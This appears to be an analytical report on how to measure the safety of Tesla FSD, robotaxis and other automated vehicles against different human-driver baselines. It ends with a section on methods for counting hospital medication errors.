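In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly averages of the miles its cars drove between crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, it claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) gives the US average as one crash per 702,000 miles, which made Autopilot look nine times as safe as the average American driver. Electrek (2025) complained that Tesla did not release the crash counts or mileage behind these averages.

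Tesla revised its method in November 2025:

| | Quarterly reports from 2018 | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | FSD (Supervised) |
| Serious crashes | An airbag or similar restraint goes off | The same, now called a "major collision" |
| Milder crashes | Not counted | "Minor collision": the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but no restraint goes off |
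| Roads | Combined | Freeways and other roads also shown separately |
| When a crash counts against the system | It was on in the last five seconds | The same |

The newest American figures for major collisions come from two news reports. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese article from July, gives the first two rows below, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the others:

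| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on and the driver supervising | 5.5 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The Teslas without them are mostly early models that never had them.

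Tesla also publishes European figures, but they depend on very few crashes. In July 2026 it said FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving there. The ratio later fell to 4.1 as mileage grew, according to EVwire. FSD was on in only 12 of the collisions behind the later figure, Reuters reported in a story carried by Webull. With a count that small, chance variation means the ratio could be between about 2.3 and 8.

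### Freeway miles and city miles

Suppose people and a driving system each cover 100 million miles. Both have one crash per million miles on freeways and four per million on city streets, so the system is no safer on either. But the system does 90% of its driving on freeways, and people do only 30% of theirs there:

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Freeway crashes | City crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
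| People | 30 million | 70 million | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| System | 90 million | 10 million | 90 | 40 | 130 |

The system has 58% fewer crashes than people. Even if it crashed 20% more often than people on both kinds of road, it would have 156 crashes and still look about twice as safe. Weighting by road type, as Waymo does by location, corrects for the difference in where they drive. On the system's mix of roads, people would have 90 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 130 crashes, the same number as the system.

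Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, applied this kind of correction to Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. The main comparison is between Teslas driven with Autopilot on and Teslas driven manually with active safety features, so it doesn't compare Autopilot with the average American driver. The paper's abstract calls these groups "Level 3" and "Level 2" vehicles, but the main text correctly classes Autopilot as Level 2 and the safety features as Level 1.

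Over the 11 quarters, Tesla's figures averaged 27.6 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot, 43% lower than the 48.7 without it. The reports didn't show which roads people had used, so Goodall took the mix of roads from a naturalistic driving study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Much of the driving in that study was around Boston. Drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles, but only 30% of their manual miles, on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways.

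The correction also requires knowing how much more often people crash on other roads. The filmed drivers in SHRP 2 had 386 fairly serious crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, a ratio of 2.01. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas and converted both groups to SHRP 2's mix of 28% freeway driving and 72% other driving:

**adjusted rate = reported rate × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) ÷ (f + (1 − f) × 2.01)**

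Here f is the group's share of miles on freeways. The formula multiplies the Autopilot rate by about 1.61 and the manual rate by about 1.01. The adjusted rates are 44.6 for Autopilot and 49.4 for manual driving, so Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%. In individual quarters, the adjusted Autopilot crash rate ranges from 32% lower than the manual rate to 9% higher.

The 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. Goodall chose the SHRP 2 crash category that seemed closest to Tesla's definition, but many crashes in it would not set off an airbag. Other ratios give very different answers:

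| Crashes per mile on other roads, relative to freeways | Source of the ratio | Autopilot compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | SHRP 2, airbag crashes only | 47% fewer crashes |
| 2.0 | SHRP 2, the wider category Goodall used | 10% fewer |
| 3.5 | Tesla's manual driving in 2025, major collisions | 34% more |

The ratio of 0.9 comes from only about nine crashes. Tesla's ratio of 3.5 covers the right kind of crash, but it comes from a later period and uses a different definition of a freeway. Goodall's reanalysis shows that the mix of roads could explain most or even all of Autopilot's advantage, but it can't establish the exact share.

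Tesla has since published the collision counts and mileage that Goodall lacked, though for FSD rather than Autopilot. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for approval in Europe, covers North America from January to October 2025. Its manual group has active safety features:

| Type of road | FSD miles (millions) | Major collisions with FSD | Expected at the manual rate | Difference |
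|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 1,206 | 142 | 257 | −45% |
| Arterial roads | 201 | 29 | 92 | −69% |
| Urban collector roads | 423 | 162 | 321 | −50% |
| Local roads | 82 | 49 | 82 | −40% |
| All | 1,912 | 382 | 753 | −49% |

Without this weighting, FSD would appear to have 61% fewer major collisions. So the mix of roads favours FSD too, but it explains much less of the gap than it did for Autopilot, partly because drivers now use FSD for a lot of city driving.

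A changing mix of roads can also make the system look worse over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that city driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. If the crash rate on each type of road stayed at its 2025 level, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%.

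### Older drivers and newer cars

Tesla owners tend to be at an age when people crash less. In a 2018 survey that Goodall used, 48% of owners were 55 to 74 years old, compared with 27% of licensed drivers. Fewer than 1% of owners were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. SHRP 2 drivers under 25 crashed more than twice as often per mile as those aged 55 to 74.

Goodall estimated that Teslas would have about 11% more crashes if their drivers had the same mix of ages as American drivers in general, so age makes Teslas look safer than the US average. Age doesn't change Goodall's 10% figure, because the calculation assumes that people using Autopilot and people driving manually have the same mix of ages. If older owners use Autopilot more than younger ones do, age makes Autopilot look safer in that comparison too.

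The cars also differ. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and many vehicles of that age lack automatic emergency braking. Teslas that people drive manually with active safety features go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the US average, and that advantage has nothing to do with FSD. Teslas using FSD go 2.5 times as far as those manually driven Teslas, and multiplying the two factors gives the total advantage of about 8.3 over the US average.

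Even the comparison between Teslas may favour newer cars. The FSD data cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer, while the manual-driving data seem to include older Teslas.

The US average also includes less serious crashes. Tesla divides the total miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. A car with a broken wheel and no deployed airbag counts in the US average, but Tesla would not count the same damage to one of its own cars as a major collision. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter to NHTSA that federal data have a separate category for airbag deployments, which would be a closer match (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

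In Goodall's data, the comparison depends heavily on which crashes are counted. SHRP 2 drivers had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as Autopilot's 27.6, but 668 crashes in the wider category. Before any correction for differences in roads, Autopilot therefore looks either no safer than ordinary drivers or 24 times as safe. Goodall concluded that Tesla's reports could not support a direct comparison with the public.

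Tesla replies that tow-away crashes are the closest match to its major collisions among the federal sources it considered, and that unreported crashes and other limitations could make the US average too high or too low. It considers the comparison between Teslas more direct and says the US average serves only to support it.

Tesla had no separate US figures for freeways or minor collisions that matched its own categories, so it estimated them using the proportions in its manually driven fleet. The resulting US averages are therefore not independent evidence about freeway driving or minor collisions.

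Missing data could also make Teslas look safer than the US average. Tesla relies on its cars to transmit crash data, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, mentions several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. This affects Teslas with FSD on and off, so it probably distorts the comparison between them less.

### When drivers switch the system on or take over

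Drivers may use FSD on a clear afternoon and take over in heavy rain. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, so some dangerous miles count as manual driving. Goodall notes that drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. These switches to manual driving make the system look safer, while drivers who turn FSD on because they are tired or have been drinking make it look worse. Switching to manual when the risk is higher is probably more common, but Tesla's published data aren't enough to confirm this.

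Tesla acknowledges the problem. Its dashboard doesn't adjust the crash rates for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult manoeuvres, and the company warns against reading the results as proof that FSD caused the difference.

One of Tesla's analyses does compare similar owners and cars, since it covers lane changes in cars with Hardware 4 whose owners had enabled FSD. On freeways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99% lower rate with FSD. Across all freeway driving, FSD had only 52% fewer minor collisions. Drivers may be taking over for the hardest merges, which would explain part of the difference. Matching the owners doesn't solve this, because each owner still chooses when to use FSD.

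Drivers also take over when something is about to go wrong, as the test drivers in Google's cars did. This prevents some crashes and makes the software look safer than it would be alone.

Suppose a driver takes over from FSD too late, struggles to regain control and hits a barrier eight seconds later. Tesla would count this as a manual crash, because it attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, but Koopman objects that they can need much longer in an unexpected emergency.

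The manual group had 12,668 major collisions in the 2025 data, so misclassifying even a small share of them would matter. If about 350, or less than 3%, really belonged to FSD, FSD's 49% advantage would disappear. The five-second rule would then be missing nearly half of FSD's crashes, which seems unlikely, but Tesla could check by repeating the count with a 30-second rule.

### Tesla's robotaxis

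Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had driven 800,000 miles, or 57,000 per crash. It compared this with Tesla's figure for human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which made the robotaxis appear to crash four times as often.

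The comparison has errors in both directions. It makes the robotaxis look worse because federal rules cover some impacts too gentle to meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision. But the human monitors could prevent crashes, so the software looks safer than it would without them.

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In July, its AI chief said the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts about nine driverless crashes in federal reports for May to July, so the claim depends on what "notable" means.

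Even a record of no major collisions would have been weak evidence. Tesla's November 2025 report gave the US average off freeways as one major collision per 505,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a major collision.

Through September, the driverless fleet had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles, by Motorhead's count. Crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster. If Tesla's July figure and Motorhead's total measure the same thing, the rate fell from roughly 24 crashes per million miles to about 9, although Motorhead interprets the higher monthly counts as a deterioration. Both rates include every reported crash, however minor, so neither is comparable with police records of human drivers' crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already,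 Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives a newer count of eight crashes in two months for Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi, but without mileage it can't be compared with these rates.

Some human control remained after Tesla removed the monitors. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them after January 22, in which a remote operator was driving. Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five. Counting these crashes against the software makes it look worse, but remote operators may also take over in situations where the software would have crashed.

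### What would settle the matter

In the 2025 data, Teslas with FSD on and a driver supervising had about half as many serious crashes per mile as manually driven Teslas on the same types of road. The data don't show how much of the difference FSD caused, or how FSD would perform without a supervisor. Koopman judged that nothing useful followed from the November 2025 report and that a fair comparison might even find FSD more dangerous. The later figures by road type make it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but don't rule it out.

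The senators want NHTSA to require companies to publish mileage, crash severity, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any safety claim. Outsiders could then compare FSD with manual driving on the same roads in similar weather and traffic. A better comparison would also match cars of the same age and include the same drivers with the system on and off. To judge the software alone, researchers would need to know how often drivers took over and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

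An experiment would deal with the drivers' choices more directly. Tesla could offer FSD free to a random half of a group of owners who don't have it, then compare all crashes per mile in the two halves, whether or not FSD was on. It wouldn't matter when drivers switched the system on or how many seconds before a crash they took over. If owners with the offer used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved their crash rate on those miles, they would have 15% fewer crashes overall. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 130,000 cars in each half for a year, and Tesla has more than three million cars on US roads.

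## Choosing which drivers the machine should beat

Comparing people and machines on the same roads still requires choosing which people belong in the human baseline. An average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or reading their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but calls being safer than humans "an unlivable standard".

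This objection mixes two questions: whether replacing today's drivers with machines would reduce harm, and whether the machine drives as well as a driver ought to. Scanlon and colleagues similarly distinguish the "status quo" of driving from what society expects of the technology. The two questions need different reference populations, meaning the people whose performance the baseline represents.

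### Reducing harm and driving well

Suppose the people of a city drive 100 million miles a year. They drive 90 million of those miles sober and alert, with 2 injury crashes per million miles, and the other 10 million drunk, exhausted or distracted, with 22 per million. That makes 400 crashes, or 4 per million miles on average. A machine with 3 per million is 25% safer than the average driver but has 50% more crashes than the alert ones. Its effect on the city depends on whose driving it replaces:

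| Miles the machine takes over | Crashes before | Crashes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Only the 10 million impaired miles | 400 | 210 | −190 |
| Only the 90 million alert miles | 400 | 490 | +90 |

A baseline for measuring whether the machine reduces harm should cover the drivers it replaces, including the drunk ones. Leaving out drunk drivers would hide much of the benefit. But the citywide average is the right baseline only if the machine replaces a cross-section of the city's driving, and a robotaxi service may not. Some of its passengers would otherwise have driven home from a bar, and others would have hired a sober driver.

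Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. Streetsblog cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, so even a very good human driver is too weak a baseline for those trips. Miles driven without a passenger also affect the comparison. If a robotaxi needs 15% more miles than a human driver to serve the same trips, an 82% reduction in crashes per mile becomes a 79% reduction per trip.

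Who switches to the machine doesn't affect whether it drives as well as it should. In the example, it drives worse than an alert driver in all three rows, including the one where it prevents 190 crashes.

### Ride-hail drivers

Robotaxis compete with people who drive for companies like Uber and Lyft, so those drivers are an obvious reference population. Both spend the day picking people up at the kerb on the same streets. In 2023, Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published a crash rate for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national mileage data weren't detailed enough to provide that rate.

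Flannagan and colleagues used two fleets that operated between 2016 and 2018. UMTRI's fleet had 1,149 cars, and the researchers looked for crashes in driving data and insurance information. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran a fleet of 89 cars with more precise instruments. Some cars belonged to both fleets, so the researchers could check how many crashes each method missed.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, list the results for each fleet next to the crashes that Uber reported to a California regulator:

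| San Francisco ride-hail drivers | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's reports, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| UMTRI fleet | 5.4 million | 196 | 36.2 |
| Virginia Tech fleet | 0.4 million | 21 | 50.5 |
| Both fleets, combined by a statistical model | 5.6 million | | 64.9 |

The combined rate is higher than either fleet's because the model adds an estimate of the crashes that each method missed. In a simplified example, one method finds 10 crashes in the shared cars, the other finds 8, and 5 crashes appear on both lists. The second method caught 5 of the first method's 10, so it probably catches about half of all crashes. Since it found 8, the true number is about 16.

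This kind of estimate depends on matching the two lists correctly. If a clock error hides one of the five matches, the second method appears to catch only 40% of crashes, and the estimate rises from 16 to 20. Chen and Shladover suspect that the study similarly counted some crashes twice because the records didn't quite line up. They also found it unclear how the researchers decided which crashes had happened inside the study area. Both problems could make human drivers look more dangerous than they were.

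Scanlon and colleagues also object that the study has no clear reporting threshold. Most of the crashes were very mild. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* counts 66 crashes above a cut-off of about 5 mph, or 11.8 per million miles. About 82% of the estimated total fell below that cut-off. The rate of 11.8 is close to Waymo's corrected police figure of 10.5 for the city, so unreported light contacts may explain most of the gap between 10.5 and 64.9.

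Cruise and General Motors, which owned it, both supported the research. A General Motors subsidiary owned UMTRI's fleet and part of Virginia Tech's, and Cruise developed the statistical model that produced the 64.9 figure. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but Cruise benefited from a high human crash rate, and its model raised that rate well above what either fleet had recorded.

Cruise also wanted a rate for crashes that were mainly the human driver's fault. It assumed half were, so it divided the crash rate of 64.9 by two. That is a fair guess for crashes between two similar drivers, but too low for crashes with no other vehicle. Uber, by contrast, reports that its driver was mainly responsible for 23% of crashes and the other party for 55%, with the rest undetermined. Uber has an incentive to blame the other party, so neither figure is a good basis for comparing fault.

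The choice between the two ride-hail baselines can decide whether a robotaxi company looks safe. Chen and Shladover counted 14 crashes in about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 44 in about 730,000 for Cruise:

| Driverless cars in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Compared with Uber's reports | Compared with Flannagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 14.1 | 9% lower | 78% lower |
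| Cruise | 60.5 | 3.9 times as high | 7% lower |

Cruise itself had reported 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Those were different miles, which may explain part of the difference.

Neither baseline uses the same threshold for counting a crash as the robotaxi data. Uber drivers, unlike the robotaxi companies, could leave a scrape unreported, so this baseline makes the robotaxis look worse. Flannagan and colleagues' rate includes very light contacts, which makes it a better match, but its method may overcount them.

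It is also unclear whether ride-hail drivers are safer than other drivers. Chen and Shladover expect them to be at higher risk because they tend to be younger, are more often male and work longer hours. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report from a New York campaign group, takes the opposite view and recommends requiring robotaxi companies to compare themselves with professional drivers before they can get a licence.

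The report originally had numbers to support this, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Its researchers calculated that New York's for-hire drivers were 14 times as safe as typical drivers, and that Waymo's cars had 1.5 times as many crashes involving serious injury or death per mile as the for-hire fleet. They have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

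The ratio of 1.5 was weak evidence even before the retraction, because Waymo had only three such crashes. Chance alone gives a range of about 0.3 to 4.4. In one of the three crashes, described in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), a Tesla driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. Removing that crash would lower the ratio to 1, though a fair count would also have to remove similar crashes from the for-hire record.

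New York may still license safer drivers than other cities. If so, its drivers are the right baseline for a robotaxi service in New York, but we can learn little from them about the drivers Waymo replaces in Phoenix.

### Drivers of recent cars

A person choosing between a robotaxi and a new car might want to know how the machine compares with people whose cars have automatic emergency braking. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues studied this in 2024 for Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, using insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the main results, from which the approximate human claims follow:

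| Type of claim | Waymo | All drivers, same distance | Drivers of recent cars, same distance | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | about 64 | 88% and 86% |
| Injury | 2 | about 25 | about 20 | 92% and 90% |

The newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general, a difference too small to change the result much. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, its reduction in injury claims compared with drivers of recent cars could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

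These are third-party liability claims, in which somebody asks the insurer to pay for harm that the insured driver allegedly caused, so the number of claims can differ from the number of crashes. If a careless driver hits a parked robotaxi, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer and doesn't count against Waymo. If the robotaxi scrapes a parked car and the car's owner never complains, there is no claim. One crash can also lead to several claims.

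Jang's data suggest that few crashes become claims. Waymo reported 648 crashes over 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million miles, and there were 11 claims over 25.3 million miles, or 0.43 per million miles. That is about 13 reported crashes for every claim, although the two figures cover different periods.

Insurance claims cover damage whether or not police came to the scene, and liability claims indicate who caused a crash better than police records do. But the share of crashes that lead to claims may differ between human drivers and machines. Two drivers can settle a dented door in cash to protect their premiums, whereas someone hit by a robotaxi has little reason not to claim against a large company. This makes human drivers look safer by comparison. Robotaxi video can also defeat a false claim that a human driver would have had to pay, which biases the comparison the other way.

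Timing can favour the machine as well. People sometimes claim for an injury months after a crash, so the latest miles in any study have fewer claims than they eventually will. Analysts can wait for the claims to come in, or apply the same cut-off to the human and machine data.

The mileage figures for human drivers are a weak point. Chen and Shladover note that an earlier Swiss Re study of Waymo had to rely on estimates of how far insured people drive each year. Insurers usually know where customers live but not which streets they use, so the human mileage may include a lot of easy freeway driving, which favours people. Chen and Shladover also criticise the study for combining San Francisco and Phoenix, because readers can't see how the result differs between two very different cities.

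One reason to compare the machine with drivers of recent cars is that most people will be driving similar cars in ten years. A machine that only beats a fleet full of old cars may lose its lead as those cars are scrapped. But people who buy new cars differ from people who don't. They may be older and richer, as Tesla owners are, so their lower claim rate doesn't show how much the cars' equipment helps. An estimate of the harm a robotaxi prevents this year should include old cars in the baseline, because they are still on the road.

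### Sober drivers

Alcohol is the most familiar reason to distrust the average driver as a benchmark. *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, from the technology trade association NetChoice, puts 2023 US deaths in alcohol-impaired driving crashes at 12,429, close to a third of all road deaths.

A crash rate for sober drivers would be their crashes divided by their miles. Police can test drivers after a serious crash, which gives the top of the fraction. But nobody records how many miles people drive drunk and get home safely, so nobody knows how many miles to leave out of the bottom. The missing number matters less than it seems to, as some algebra shows:

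**sober rate ÷ average rate = (1 − drunk drivers' share of crashes) ÷ (1 − drunk drivers' share of miles)**

If drunk drivers account for 30% of fatal crashes, the result depends on their share of miles as follows:

| Share of miles driven drunk | Sober rate, compared with the average | Drunk rate, compared with the sober rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% lower | 42 times as high |
| 3% | 28% lower | 14 times as high |
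| 10% | 22% lower | 4 times as high |

The rate for drunk drivers is almost impossible to estimate precisely, but the rate for sober drivers stays within a fairly narrow range. That range is wider for a robotaxi in a nightlife district, where drunk drivers may cover a much larger share of the miles at midnight than they do nationally.

The numerator is also less reliable than it looks. Official figures count a death as alcohol-related if any driver in the crash was over the limit, so they include crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one. Those crashes belong in the sober baseline, because a drunk driver can hit a robotaxi too. Removing them would hold the robotaxi to the record of people who share the road only with sober drivers. Police often don't test anyone after minor crashes, so drunk drivers' share of those is largely guesswork.

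Even so, drunk drivers can't explain most of Waymo's lead. If they caused 30% of injury crashes and drove 3% of the miles, comparing Waymo with only sober drivers would lower its reported 82% reduction in injury crashes to 75%. Alcohol is probably involved in a smaller share of injury crashes than of deaths, so the real change should be smaller.

Tiredness and distraction are harder to measure, because no breath test detects them. Naturalistic studies offer a way round the missing mileage. Researchers compare random moments of ordinary driving with the moments before crashes, and see how much more common a behaviour is before a crash. Scanlon and colleagues describe how Goodall used such comparisons to estimate the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. For a single risk factor, the adjustment is:

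**model driver's rate = average rate ÷ (1 − p + p × R)**

Here p is the share of driving with the risk factor present, and R is the crash rate with the factor present divided by the rate without it. If people are distracted half the time and distraction doubles their crash rate, an attentive driver has a third fewer crashes than average.

When analysts remove several risk factors, they can remove too many crashes if the factors overlap. Suppose alcohol and distraction each account for 30% of crashes. Treating them as unrelated leaves 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of crashes. But if the same drivers were both drunk and distracted in all of those crashes, 70% should remain. The mistake makes the model driver look too safe and holds the machine to an unfairly high standard. People also choose when to look at their phones, often when the road is quiet, so the measured R may be too low for a busy street.

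### Drivers who exist only in a model

Analysts can avoid the mileage problem by writing down how a good driver would react and simulating that driver in a particular situation. They then put the machine in the same situation and compare the outcomes. This method doesn't produce a crash rate, but it can show whether a good driver would have avoided a given crash.

Waymo's benchmark is a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Reaction time starts when another road user does something an attentive driver wouldn't expect, such as rolling past a stop line. The modelled driver responds quickly if the change is sudden and obvious, and more slowly if the evidence builds up gradually. Waymo intends this as a higher standard than ordinary driving, because no real person watches the right place all the time.

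Waymo first tested its software on reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Chen and Shladover report that the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in every simulation except those where another vehicle hit the car from behind. In 2022, Waymo compared the software with its modelled driver in a smaller set of these crashes, in which the simulated car had to respond to someone else's mistake. The modelled driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes, and the software prevented 75%. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 84% with the modelled driver and by 93% with the software.

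The software did better than the modelled attentive driver, but by only one crash in eight. The crashes came from records of fatal crashes, so real drivers had failed to avoid any of them. The set leaves out the thousands of times that drivers in Chandler braked in time, and the software might have mishandled some of those. This selection effect favours the software over the real drivers. It is less of a problem for the comparison with the modelled driver, since the software and the model faced the same crashes, but Waymo built both.

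Regulators use a simpler model. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and its guidance models how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. The model helps regulators separate crashes the system should prevent from those a competent driver couldn't have prevented.

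Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another moves into its lane at 30 km/h. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second:

1. In the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, the gap shrinks by 9.6 metres.
2. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 4.5 metres.
3. At full braking, it shrinks by 2.4 metres before the two speeds match.

The competent driver therefore needs a gap of at least 16.5 metres. A different delay before braking changes the answer considerably:

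| Driver | Delay before braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with a fast reaction | 0.5 seconds | 11.1 metres |
| Competent driver in the regulation | 1.15 seconds | 16.5 metres |
| Same driver, looking away for the first second | 2.15 seconds | 24.9 metres |

If the gap is 20 metres, the competent driver avoids the crash and the distracted one doesn't, so a machine that crashes fails the test. At 14 metres the competent driver crashes too. Under this model, a machine that also crashed would pass, even though one that reacted quickly could have stopped in time. A standard based on human reactions can therefore be too easy for a machine when quick braking is enough to avoid a crash.

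This benchmark may be too hard or irrelevant in other settings. The braking model starts when the other car is already moving over. A careful driver might have seen it drifting towards the line and left more room, but a comparison that begins with the emergency does not measure that foresight. A committee also chose the reaction times. Lengthening the delay by 0.3 seconds would add 2.5 metres to the gap in the example and excuse more crashes.

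### The careful and competent driver in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The first aim sets a standard of good driving, and the second concerns the harm that current drivers cause.

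The Act doesn't define the first aim numerically. The government collected evidence on the principles between June and September 2025, including views on how to interpret and measure the standard. It planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which British courts define as driving below what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. Judges apply that test to a particular act, such as pulling out without looking, so they have never needed to know how many crashes careful drivers have per million miles. To check a whole fleet against the standard, a regulator would have to estimate that rate, with all the difficulties of the sober baseline, or simulate a careful driver in many situations.

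One argument for the higher standard is that a crash rate leaves out bad driving that happens not to hurt anybody. Streetsblog complains that Waymo's cars have passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. A careful driver wouldn't do either, and an 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't excuse it. Another is that people can refuse to ride with a drunk driver but can't choose which machines share the street with them.

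The usual reply is that a standard nobody meets in practice is of little use for estimating lives saved. Scanlon and colleagues concede that idealised baselines may be closer to what society expects, but warn that they don't measure a technology's effect on the status quo. In the city with 400 crashes a year, keeping the machine off the road until it matched the alert drivers would lead to 100 extra crashes for each year of waiting, if the machine would otherwise have replaced every driver. If it would have replaced only the alert drivers, waiting would prevent 90 crashes a year.

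The reply is a strong argument against using an ideal driver to decide whether robotaxis do more good than harm, but a weaker one against using an ideal driver to judge a single crash. Chen and Shladover describe a proposal by Koopman and others under which a company would not be liable if its vehicle had reduced the risk as a reasonable human driver would have. They say it is unclear how anyone would check this in practice. For a conflict like the cut-in, the vehicle's record of distances and speeds would at least be a starting point, and nobody would need to know how many miles careful people drive.

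## Measuring the errors of doctors and nurses

Medical errors are harder to count than crashes, because many leave no visible trace. If a nurse gives a patient 10 milligrams of a drug instead of 5, the patient may feel nothing and the chart may still show 5. Hospitals have to search for such errors, and the rate they find depends on the method they use.

### Three counts of the same doses

Flynn and colleagues tested this in *Comparison of Methods for Detecting Medication Errors in 36 Hospitals and Skilled-Nursing Facilities* (2002). They applied three methods to the same 2,556 doses. In direct observation, someone follows the nurse, writes down what each patient receives and compares the notes with the prescriptions. In chart review, someone looks for errors in the patients' records afterwards. The third method was to read the incident reports that staff had filed. A research pharmacist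 confirmed 457 errors in total:

| Method | Errors found | Error rate per dose | Share of confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 11.7% | 66% |
| Chart review | 17 | 0.7% | 4% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| All confirmed errors | 457 | 17.9% | 100% |

US police records miss about a third of injury crashes, but these incident reports missed 456 of 457 errors.

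A nurse who gives the wrong dose usually believes it is the right one and charts it that way, so the record doesn't show the error. Incident reports can miss these errors too. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a review of observation studies, points out that people can report an error only if they know they made it. Those who do know may still not report it. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) attributes this to time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of any obvious benefit from reporting.

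Suppose a hospital tests a robot that gives the wrong dose 2% of the time and logs every mistake. Its error rate would be about 50 times the nurses' rate calculated from incident reports, but about a sixth of their rate measured by direct observation.

Prompting staff to report errors helps somewhat. In *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department*, nurses who filled in a special form for a month reported 288 errors, or 1.2% of doses. That was far more than the hospital's usual reporting system recorded, but still far below the rates that observers found in the American study. Relias Media's *Medication errors present benchmarking headache, no consistent measures* warns that a higher recorded rate may only mean that a hospital is better at finding its errors.

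Direct observation has weaknesses too. The observers missed a third of the confirmed errors, and nurses may take more care when somebody is watching, which would make them look safer than they normally are. It also costs $4.82 per dose, compared with $0.63 for chart review.

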